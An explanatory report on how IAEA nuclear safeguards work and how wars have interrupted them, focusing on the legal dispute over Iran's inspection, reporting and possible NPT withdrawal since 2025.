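# IAEA safeguards and inspector presence during armed conflict

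## How nuclear safeguards work and where war has interrupted them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an autonomous agency in the United Nations system that has worked from Vienna since 1957. It promotes the civilian use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of bookkeeping, measurements, seals, cameras and visits by inspectors, and are based on an agreement between the IAEA and the inspected state. War can interrupt most of these checks at once. Inspectors leave for their own safety, the government may not let them back in, cameras lose power, and the material may end up under rubble or in territory held by another army.

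### The bargain and the three kinds of agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards to verify that promise. In exchange, all members keep the right to use civilian nuclear energy and to take part in trade in nuclear equipment and know-how. All members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for handling it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material is under safeguards. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), which has no legal force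 but is the most convenient guide to the vocabulary, sets out these terms.

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere, whether or not the state has declared it. These agreements follow a template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under the template, a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, once it has agreed with the IAEA when safeguards will stop and start again.

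India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have item-specific agreements. These cover only the items they list, such as an imported reactor, its fuel and its heavy water, and forbid any military use of them. Inspectors have no mandate to examine a weapons programme that doesn't use those items, even if it is in the next building.

The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. The state offers a list of civilian facilities, the IAEA picks some to inspect, and the state may later withdraw material as the agreement provides. These agreements can do little to restrain a country that already has nuclear weapons. Their purpose was partly commercial, because non-nuclear-weapon states worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against rivals that were not inspected.

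Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives a total of 190 states. UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* gives 182 countries with agreements. The lower figure appears to include only comprehensive agreements, since the other two kinds account for the difference of eight.

A state with any of these agreements can also conclude an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors had found undeclared nuclear material in states with comprehensive agreements. Until then, safeguards had concentrated on the sites that states chose to declare. The IAEA already had the legal right to look for undeclared material, but it had few practical means of doing so.

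### One inspection cycle

A state first sends the IAEA a report on all the nuclear material covered by its safeguards agreement, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses this report to create an inventory, which it keeps up to date. Plant operators and a national authority do the day-to-day accounting, and the IAEA audits their work with its own measurements.

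States account for nuclear material by material balance area, a zone (often a plant or part of one) drawn so that staff can measure everything that enters it, leaves it or sits in it. For each area, the state reports inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. It also sends a material balance report within 30 days after the operator counts and measures the material present. If an unusual incident suggests that more material than an agreed limit may have gone missing, the state must send the IAEA a special report without delay.

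The IAEA also checks the design of each facility, a process called design information verification. The state fills in a questionnaire about the facility's layout, the route that nuclear material takes through it and the equipment that handles the material, and inspectors then visit to check the answers. The usefulness of this process depends a good deal on how early the state provides the information. Under the original rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant, by which time the plant was nearly finished. Since 1992, the IAEA has asked for the information as soon as the state decides to build.

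Then come the inspections. For routine ones the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at larger plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week at most other places, though it may make some visits unannounced. INFCIRC/153 limits inspectors quite tightly:

- They may go only to agreed strategic points and to the records.
- They may not run any equipment or give orders to plant staff, only ask the operator to do something.
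- The state may send its own people along.
- The total effort has a ceiling. For a reactor with more than a token amount of material it is 50 inspector-days a year. For a large plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% the ceiling is at least 450.

If the information provided by the state seems inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection with wider access. It must consult the state first, and any unresolved dispute over access goes to the Board.

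On site, inspectors compare the plant's records with the reports the state sent to the IAEA, count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. They measure only a statistical sample of the material because measuring everything would take too long. The IAEA's glossary lists the tricks they must watch for, including false shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies, and fuel borrowed from another plant for the visit.

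Borrowing is one reason inspectors leave seals and cameras behind. Cameras record what moves while inspectors are away, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a reactor. If a reactor core has stayed under seal since the last full check, inspectors don't need to verify the fuel inside again until the reactor is next opened. They can skip this check only while the record is unbroken, a condition the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge.

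The IAEA draws a conclusion for each state once a year, and the wording depends on the state's agreement. If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Otherwise it concludes at most that *declared* material did. In a count from the early 2020s published by Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, 72 countries had the wider conclusion. Another 60 had the narrower one while the IAEA continued its evaluation, and 45 without an Additional Protocol in force also had only the narrower one. The conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan covers the listed items. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states covers the selected facilities and allows for material withdrawn under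 the terms of their agreements.

### The material balance

INFCIRC/153 makes accountancy the main measure, with seals and cameras in support. The central calculation is a subtraction:

**Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

The opening and closing inventories are measured physical inventories. The first three terms together give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there. "Receipts" and "shipments" cover all increases and decreases, so in a reactor they also include plutonium that forms in the fuel and uranium that is used up.

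A hypothetical fuel plant handles highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with 20% or more of the isotope U-235. The plant starts the year with 200.0 kg of U-235, receives 120.0 kg and ships 110.0 kg, so its records show 210.0 kg. At the end of the year, staff measure 209.2 kg. The 0.8 kg difference is the material unaccounted for.

If the books list 210 kg of uranium and the staff find 0.8 kg less, probably nobody has taken it. Scales and laboratory tests have errors, and uranium dust sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.3% when a uranium fabrication plant closes its balance, which is 0.63 kg for 210 kg. A discrepancy of 0.8 kg is about 1.3 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, in roughly one year out of five. If the staff had found only 200 kg, the gap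 would be about sixteen standard errors. Measurement error could not explain that, so either the books would be wrong or the uranium would be somewhere it should not be.

Someone could steal a small amount of nuclear material each year and keep the loss within the measurement error. To detect this, the IAEA adds up the discrepancies over several periods, which works because random errors partly cancel while steady theft adds up. Where material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation.

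War prevents the physical count needed for the closing inventory. The IAEA can still add reported receipts and subtract reported shipments as long as the state sends reports, but this only updates the book figure. Without a new count to compare with that figure, the IAEA cannot close the balance.

### How much material, and how soon

How large a loss matters? The IAEA's yardstick is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which nobody can exclude the making of one nuclear explosive. It is not the critical mass, because it allows for losses in processing. The values are:

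| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| HEU | 25 kg of contained U-235 |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg of contained U-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The word "contained" is easy to miss. At 60% enrichment it takes about 42 kg of uranium to hold 25 kg of U-235.

The IAEA expects an error of 1% when accounting for material at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant had to account for 800 kg of plutonium, the standard error would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. At a plant of that size, accountancy cannot rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, so the IAEA has to rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

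Speed of detection matters as much as quantity, because inspectors need to discover missing material before it becomes a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Plutonium or HEU already in metal form would take 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds such as oxides fall at the lower end of a range of one to three weeks, with mixtures and scrap at the upper end. Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel would take one to three months, and uranium enriched to below 20% would take three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the factories exist and that the rest of the weapon is ready and tested, and they exclude the time for transport and final assembly.

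The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for detecting diversion. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of unirradiated HEU within a month. Its traditional goals are three months for plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These are performance targets for the IAEA, and missing one does not prove that material has been diverted, but each missed check raises the chance of an undetected diversion. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency told Iran at the end of July 2025, some six weeks after the bombing of its nuclear sites began, that verification of its HEU was already overdue. By late February 2026, the HEU had gone unverified for more than eight months.

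### From the inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA informs the state of the results of inspections and of its conclusions for each material balance area. A corrected entry or a better explanation resolves many discrepancies at this stage. Unresolved discrepancies go to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Inspectors do not rule on a state's guilt. The information is confidential throughout this process, and within the IAEA only staff who need it for their work receive it.

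Under the IAEA's 1972 template, the Board has two main powers. It can decide that some action by the state is essential and urgent for verification, and call on the state to take it without delay, even while a dispute about the matter is pending. It can also find that the IAEA is not able to verify that there has been no diversion. This second power is the important one in wartime because it doesn't require proof of diversion, and the Board can use it against a state merely for keeping inspectors out. The Board has to weigh whatever assurance the inspections did provide and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration, although it can take most other disputes under the agreement there.

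On 12 June 2025 the Board used both powers against Iran in a single resolution and also found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. A finding of non-compliance does not require anyone to have seen a weapon.

After such a finding, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. Under its Statute, the IAEA can also cut off its own technical assistance and suspend the state's rights as a member, but its own sanctions go little further. It has no police or troops and cannot force its way into a site, and even its choice of inspectors needs the state's consent. Anything stronger has to come from the Council. According to UN Geneva, a referral may lead to diplomatic pressure, sanctions or calls for further negotiations. However, any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, can veto a resolution.

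### The interruptions

Since 1980, inspections have stopped repeatedly during wars or the crises around them. The table includes North Korea, although there was no open war when its government expelled the inspectors in 2002 and 2009.

| Case | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1980 | Routine inspections at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre | About two months, until January 1981 |
| Iraq, 1991 | Routine inspections | About six months, from November 1990 to May 1991 |
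| Iraq, 1998 | Inspections under Security Council resolutions | December 1998 to November 2002 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Inspections under Security Council resolutions | From March 2003; they never resumed |
| North Korea, 2002 | Inspections, seals and cameras | December 2002 to July 2007 |
| North Korea, 2009 | All monitoring on the ground | Since April 2009 |
| Libya, from 2011 | Visits to some sites | On and off since 2011 |
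| Ukraine, from 2022 | Inspections and remote data at sites under Russian occupation | Gaps of weeks to months, mainly in 2022 |
| Iran, from 2025 | All inspections from 13 June 2025 | Until late August 2025 at Bushehr; at the bombed sites the IAEA still had no access on 27 February 2026 |

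## Whether safeguards obligations continue during a war

A comprehensive safeguards agreement stays in force when the state goes to war, as both Iran and the IAEA accept. They disagree about whether a state must still carry out the agreement while other countries are bombing it. Iran says it cannot do so for the time being, while the IAEA says no circumstances would entitle Iran to stop. Both positions go further than the law does, and Iran's goes much further than the IAEA's.

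### The text of the agreement

Under INFCIRC/153, the 1972 template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, an agreement remains in force for as long as the state is a party to the NPT. The template's only suspension clause applies to older, narrower safeguards agreements, which are suspended while the comprehensive one is in force. The template has no exception for war or public emergency, though governments have included such exceptions in other treaties. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation preserves the freedom of action of states at war, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments set aside some rights in a public emergency.

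The safeguards agreement obliges the state and the IAEA to cooperate, and it has a provision on access that comes close to covering war. If a state concludes that unusual circumstances require extra limits on inspectors' access, it and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that still allow the IAEA to do its job. A government can therefore keep inspectors out of a burning plant without breaking the agreement, as long as it doesn't then refuse to discuss the next step.

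Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, follows the template. On 9 September 2025, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo that did much of what the access provision describes. It set out procedures for notifications and inspections at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran declared the arrangement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a new resolution on Iran.

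### Iran's argument and the IAEA's reply

At the end of January 2026, the IAEA asked to visit two locations that had not been bombed and asked for reports on the bombed plants. Iran replied on 2 February, as the IAEA later told its Board, that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It said that normal safeguards would conflict with its essential security, and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. In a second letter, on 6 February, Iran again called normal safeguards untenable on legal, technical and operational grounds.

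Grossi had replied to the first letter within a day. He wrote that Article 3 of Iran's agreement required it to cooperate, and that Iran could not make this duty conditional on the elimination of "perceived threats". He added that the IAEA had offered to discuss how reporting and access might work at the bombed sites, and that Iran had not taken up the offer.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, 26 days after Iran's first letter. The attack showed that Iran's fears were justified, but it doesn't settle the legal point, because nobody was bombing Iran when it wrote the letters and inspectors visited two undamaged locations in mid-February.

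Iran also wants different rules. According to The Media Line's *Iran Says IAEA Safeguards Not Built for Wartime*, Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, argued that the agreement was written for peacetime and needs revising for war. He asked for binding assurances against misuse of inspection data, and said a country under attack could not be expected to let inspectors into damaged sites immediately, since this might give its enemies sensitive information. He is partly right, because the template has no timetable for returning to a bombed plant and no procedure for inspecting one. Either side may ask to consult on an amendment, but the existing text applies until both agree to one.

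Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Najafi (2026), made the fullest legal version of Iran's case in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He told the Board on 9 September that no treaty operates in a legal vacuum, and cited the rules on impossibility and changed circumstances in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on how treaties work. The IAEA had itself stopped verification and withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons in June 2025, and Najafi asked, in effect, why the same danger should excuse the inspectors but not the host state.

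The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a joint statement delivered by Farrey (2026), *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*. They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the IAEA's repeated assurance that no current technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors from the bombed facilities. They also insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

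Grossi has since held to that principle but been more flexible about method. He repeated in a letter of 13 October that suspension was impossible, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Two weeks later he told the UN Security Council that revisiting the Cairo arrangement could help. Iran wrote on 3 November that the US president's open threats against its nuclear sites still ruled out normal safeguards. The IAEA's report of 13 November proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

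### The missing special report

The dispute is about reporting as well as access. The IAEA also wants a special report, which Article 68 of Iran's agreement requires when the state believes it may have lost material, or when the containment around the material has unexpectedly changed so much that someone could remove it without authorization.

In the summer of 2025, Grossi asked Iran for such a report, covering both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. The report would have to detail the material's location and status, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran agreed in Cairo to provide a report, and on 7 November 2025 the IAEA reminded it that its safeguards agreement required one regardless. By February 2026, Iran had not submitted a report for any of the bombed facilities, seven of which had contained declared nuclear material.

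Iran could perhaps argue that the part of Article 68 about losses doesn't apply. That duty depends on what the state believes, and if Iran thinks its uranium is safe under rubble, it may not believe that it has lost any. It would be harder to argue that the part about containment doesn't apply, because that part doesn't depend on anyone's belief, and bombs that break open a building drastically change its containment. Iran would have to make the argument site by site. It would have a better case for a tunnel whose contents remained sealed in than for a wrecked enrichment hall.

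A lack of information does not excuse Iran from reporting either. If its own engineers can't reach some of the material, Iran could report that. Its more serious reason for holding back is probably the one Kamalvandi gave about access. A list of where the enriched uranium now lies would be useful to an air force, and Iran does not trust the IAEA to keep it secret. Filing a special report would also reopen the argument about access, because under the template the IAEA may carry out a special inspection to verify what the report contains. Najafi's speech in September dealt with the dangers of access but did not address the special report.

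### Impossibility and changed circumstances

Iran relies on the 1969 Vienna Convention, but that convention covers treaties between states, and a safeguards agreement has an international organisation on one side. A companion convention of 1986 covers such agreements but went for decades without enough ratifications to enter into force. Iran's *Explanatory Note*, an earlier submission, cited the 1986 convention on another point. Iran signed the 1969 convention without ratifying it. These problems do not rule out Iran's argument, because the two conventions have nearly identical rules on impossibility and changed circumstances, and the International Court of Justice has treated those rules as largely customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified either convention.

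Under Article 61, a state may invoke impossibility only if an object indispensable for carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. The state may terminate or withdraw from the treaty if the loss is permanent, but may only suspend it if the loss is temporary. A state may not rely on an impossibility that results from its own breach.

The bombing destroyed equipment and buildings, but it does not appear to have destroyed any object indispensable to the agreement. The agreement exists to account for nuclear material, and nobody has shown that the material no longer exists. Even if material is lost, INFCIRC/153 ends safeguards on it only once the IAEA determines that it has been used up, has been diluted beyond use or has become practicably irrecoverable. The IAEA can hardly determine this without information.

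Article 62, the rule on changed circumstances, is no easier for Iran to satisfy. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Iran can argue that in 1974 it did not expect a nuclear-armed NPT member to bomb its safeguarded plants. But war itself was foreseeable, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Bushehr reactors in the 1980s while Iran's agreement remained in force. The obligations are also the same in kind. Iran must still report its material and admit inspectors, although doing so has become more dangerous and politically much harder.

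Courts have applied both doctrines strictly. In a 1997 case over dams on the Danube, Hungary invoked impossibility and changed circumstances against Slovakia and lost on both. The International Court of Justice held that the stability of treaties requires courts to accept a plea of changed circumstances only in exceptional cases. A state invoking either ground is also supposed to notify the other side of what it proposes to do and why, and normally to allow at least three months for objections. Iran would have difficulty claiming a right to suspend its obligations, because Najafi said in the same speech that Iran "has neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations".

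His speech makes more sense as a plea of force majeure. Under this rule of state responsibility, the treaty stays in force, but a state is not responsible for failing to perform it while an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. A 1990 arbitration between France and New Zealand established that difficulty alone is not enough. The excuse lasts only as long as the impossibility and covers only the duties that cannot be performed.

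On that test, Iran's excuse holds for only part of the period and some of the duties. It is persuasive during the bombing, when the IAEA also stopped work. It may still hold for parts of damaged plants that nobody can safely enter, although Iran would have to identify them and, according to the IAEA, safety no longer prevents visits. It is weak for undamaged sites, because by late February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material. Bushehr weakens it further. Iran reported four attacks on the site in March and April 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and inspectors were working there from 1 to 3 June with Iran's cooperation. The excuse is also weak for the special report, which would not require inspectors to enter the country.

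Iran's own legislation weakens the plea further. In the summer of 2025 its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to Mehr News' *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*. The law's conditions for cooperation include security for nuclear sites and scientists, which fits an argument about safety. But they also include a guarantee of Iran's right to enrich uranium, which has no bearing on whether Iran is physically able to admit inspectors. In any case, the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

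Still, the claim that safeguards can never be suspended "under any circumstances" is too strong as a statement of general law. INFCIRC/153 does not exclude the ordinary rules on impossibility, which could conceivably apply to a state that had suffered extreme destruction. The better reply to Iran is that it has not met the conditions for invoking those rules.

### The 2011 articles on armed conflict

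The Vienna Convention expressly leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN, addressed this question in its 2011 articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties. The articles are not binding. They deal with relations between states, so they apply to a safeguards agreement only by analogy.

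Under the International Law Commission's 2011 draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, whether between enemies or between a state at war and a neutral one. If the treaty has no rule of its own on the matter, the outcome depends on its subject, purpose and number of parties, and on the scale and length of the conflict. An annex lists kinds of treaty that tend to survive, including multilateral treaties that lay down general rules. The NPT fits that description fairly well, although the annex has no separate entry for arms control. The NPT's purpose also supports continuity, since a check against making nuclear weapons would be of little use if it lapsed whenever a government had most reason to want them.

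Iran's best argument, which Najafi did not use, comes from Article 14 of the Commission's text. It allows a state exercising its right of self-defence to suspend a treaty in whole or in part, insofar as the treaty's operation is incompatible with that defence. Iran could argue that telling inspectors where its uranium is would help the next attack. That is at least arguable for a limited period and for particular details, such as the exact position of a container. It is much less convincing as a reason for giving no information about any bombed facility for more than a year. Iran owes its safeguards duties to the IAEA, and through the NPT to nearly every country in the world, most of which have not attacked it. Iran would also have to give notice that it was suspending the agreement, and it denies having suspended it.

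### Leaving the treaty

A state can end its safeguards obligations more directly by withdrawing from the NPT. Article X allows this if the state "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement remains fully in force during the notice period and ends when the withdrawal takes effect.

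Some safeguards obligations may outlast a state's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Older safeguards agreements that were suspended can take effect again, but they cover only particular items, such as an imported reactor. Suppliers can also write continuing safeguards into their export contracts. The Security Council urged them to do so in 2009 and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. A special report that was already overdue would arguably remain due, though inspectors would have lost their general right to check it.

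The UN Security Council can also impose duties. Its earlier resolutions on Iran, which require a halt to enrichment under IAEA verification, do not depend on NPT membership. The Western powers and the IAEA treat these resolutions as back in force since September 2025. Iran calls their restoration void, and Russia and China reject it too.

### North Korea's two notices

Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the way it did so left its status unclear. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites, after its measurements of North Korean plutonium did not match the country's declaration. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing a joint US–South Korean military exercise and what it called the partiality of the IAEA.

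Russia, Britain and the United States, the NPT's three depositary governments, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider. Neither the depositaries nor the Council ruled the notice invalid. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed with the United States to suspend it for "as long as it considers necessary". It then claimed a special status, partly inside and partly outside the treaty, which the IAEA did not accept.

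On 10 January 2003, shortly after expelling the inspectors, North Korea revived the NPT withdrawal notice it had suspended in 1993 and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already passed before the suspension.

Article X has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. The law of treaties allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, but that is different from suspending it for later use. The notice period gives other governments and the Security Council time to respond to the events that the state cites as its reason for leaving, and most of North Korea's three months had passed during an earlier crisis, under a different US president. The more convincing view is that North Korea needed to give fresh notice, which would have taken effect on 10 April 2003 at the earliest. The NPT's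 members never decided the question, and at a meeting in 2003 the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate in his own custody to avoid a decision.

After North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the NPT, and ordered it to comply with the treaty and its old safeguards agreement whether or not it did so. The order gave those obligations a new legal basis, but inspectors returned only from 2007 to 2009, under a negotiated deal.

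### Iran's bills

In March 2026, during the new war, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT under the fastest procedure available, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. The bill would also repeal the 2015 law that implemented the nuclear deal with the world powers and endorse civilian nuclear partnerships with friendly countries. Malek Shariati, one of its backers, quoted the "extraordinary events" wording of Article X.

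In another push in September, members submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT to the board that controls the parliamentary agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 29 September the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, promised that parliament would consider withdrawal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). One member counted at least ten such bills, Mehr News reported, and another complained that his had been signed and ready for over a year.

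The delay is political. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said in late November that members would urgently pass a bill once the leadership decided to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that the decision was for the state, not parliament alone (Vesti.bg, 2026). The leadership has not decided. Araghchi insisted on 1 November that Iran remained a member and upheld its commitments, according to Khatiri (2026) in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, a commentary from the Middle East Forum, a US advocacy group hostile to Iran's government. Khatiri also quoted a member of the national security committee who feared that leaving would look like a move towards nuclear weapons. The Kremlin does not want Iran to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

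Another draft, proposed by an organisation of pro-government professors, would withdraw Iran from the NPT automatically, without a parliamentary vote, if anyone attacked its nuclear sites. The organisation argues that parliament finds it hard to meet under bombardment. ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی* describes the plan as a deterrent. The plan could speed up Iran's decision, but under Article X the government would still have to send the notice and wait three months.

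### Whether an attack is an extraordinary event

An attack by another state does not automatically qualify as grounds for withdrawing from the NPT. The event must relate to the treaty's subject matter, and an ordinary border war or naval blockade would be unlikely to meet that condition, even if it badly hurt the country. Bombing nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards, as Israel and the United States did in 2025, would meet it more easily, because such plants and their inspection are central to the NPT's bargain. The United States is also a nuclear-weapon state and a depositary of the treaty. Iran could therefore cite an event far more serious, and far more closely connected to the treaty, than the military exercise North Korea cited.

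Opponents would answer that the NPT never promised protection from air raids, so an attack doesn't mean the bargain has failed. That is a fair reply to Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman of the national security committee, who wrote in a post on X, reported by Tehran Times, that membership was meaningless because it had not prevented the strikes. It doesn't answer the Article X claim, which requires a danger to the country's supreme interests, not a broken promise. A stronger objection is that the Board had found Iran in non-compliance by the day before the first bombs fell, and Iran might be using the attack to escape that older dispute. Such bad faith would be a reason to contest the withdrawal notice and to hold Iran to account for what it did before leaving.

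Iran could probably still withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, and no court or committee has to approve its reasons. Other governments could dispute those reasons, as the treaty's depositaries did after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, and the Security Council could order inspections to continue. But Russia or China could veto a new order, and inspectors would still need Iran to let them in.

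## Who decides whether inspectors may enter: Iran since 2021

An inspection can happen only if the IAEA sends inspectors and the state lets them in. The IAEA has halted its work in Iran twice to protect its staff, when bombing began in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Iran has restricted inspections repeatedly since 2021, for reasons ranging from a dispute over a few sheets of paper to the war. The IAEA can withdraw its inspectors on its own authority but needs Iran's consent to send them back.

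### The controls on each side

The state's first form of control is its right to refuse inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA proposes each inspector by name, with nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. Accepted inspectors are called designated inspectors. The state can still object at any time after accepting an inspector, and the IAEA then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. Some states have objected to whole nationalities, as Iraq did when it excluded American inspectors in 1997.

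Inspectors may also need visas. The template requires the state to issue them as quickly as possible but sets no deadline. The Additional Protocol gives the state one month from a request to issue a visa, which must allow repeated entry for at least a year. Under the Protocol, a proposed inspector also counts as designated unless the state objects within three months.

Advance notice gives the state time to prepare, and a state that has received proper notice must let the inspectors in. It can still keep them out in practice, because they need someone to open the gate. The state may send officials to accompany the inspectors. These officials must not delay the inspection, but if they never turn up, it may not take place.

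The state can also control access through safety rules. It gives the IAEA the health and safety rules for each plant, and inspectors must follow them. In an ordinary year, this means wearing radiation badges and protective clothing. After an air raid, the rules would also have to cover unexploded bombs, leaking chemicals and unstable roofs. The people who know most about these dangers work for the government, which may not want inspectors there.

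The IAEA employs the inspectors and can order them to stop work or leave the country, even if the host government objects.

### Iran's restrictions before the bombing

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and provisionally from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the world powers. The United States left that deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, under a law its parliament had passed two months earlier to press for an end to US sanctions.

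Since then, as the IAEA told its Board in June 2026, Iran has sent no updated declarations under the protocol, and inspectors have made no visits under it. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. These workshops need not contain nuclear material, so the ordinary safeguards agreement gives inspectors no routine right to visit them. Inspectors could still go to the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they could no longer keep track of the centrifuges.

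On the same day, Iran stopped applying the rule on early design information. The rule is part of the detailed arrangements under the safeguards agreement, and the IAEA has repeatedly reminded Iran that the two sides can change these only by mutual consent.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors at once. According to Grossi, they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed this, but said Iran had used the right in a way that seriously damaged the IAEA's ability to inspect. Iran described the withdrawal as a response to pressure from the United States and three European governments on the Board. The IAEA could send replacements, but a new inspector needs time to learn what normal operation looks like inside a particular enrichment plant.

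Iran removed two more inspectors after an incident at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. At the end of an inspection on 14 May 2025, the inspectors took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna instead of returning them to the IAEA's workspace at the plant. The IAEA handed the pages back on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight. Iran did not object to the inspectors' designation until 14 August, after the United States had bombed Fordow. The IAEA called the decision unjustified because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and nobody had breached confidentiality.

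### The first halt and the law of 2 July

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA asked for immediate access, and Iran agreed. Israel attacked the next day, the IAEA cancelled the visit, and its inspectors have never seen the plant.

Accounts later differed over who stopped the inspections that day. In September 2026 Najafi told the Board that the IAEA had stopped "unilaterally". But the IAEA's September 2025 report says that it halted all field work for safety reasons "to which Iran agreed". This suggests that the initial halt was a joint decision. By the end of June, the IAEA had decided on its own to withdraw every inspector from the country. The attacks had ended on 24 June, but nobody could know how long the calm would last.

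The withdrawal was understandable, but it left the IAEA outside the country when Iran changed its rules. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law that suspended cooperation. Under the law, cooperation, including routine checks of research reactors, can resume only after the Supreme National Security Council determines that certain conditions have been met. The council is Iran's highest security body and coordinates its defence and foreign policy.

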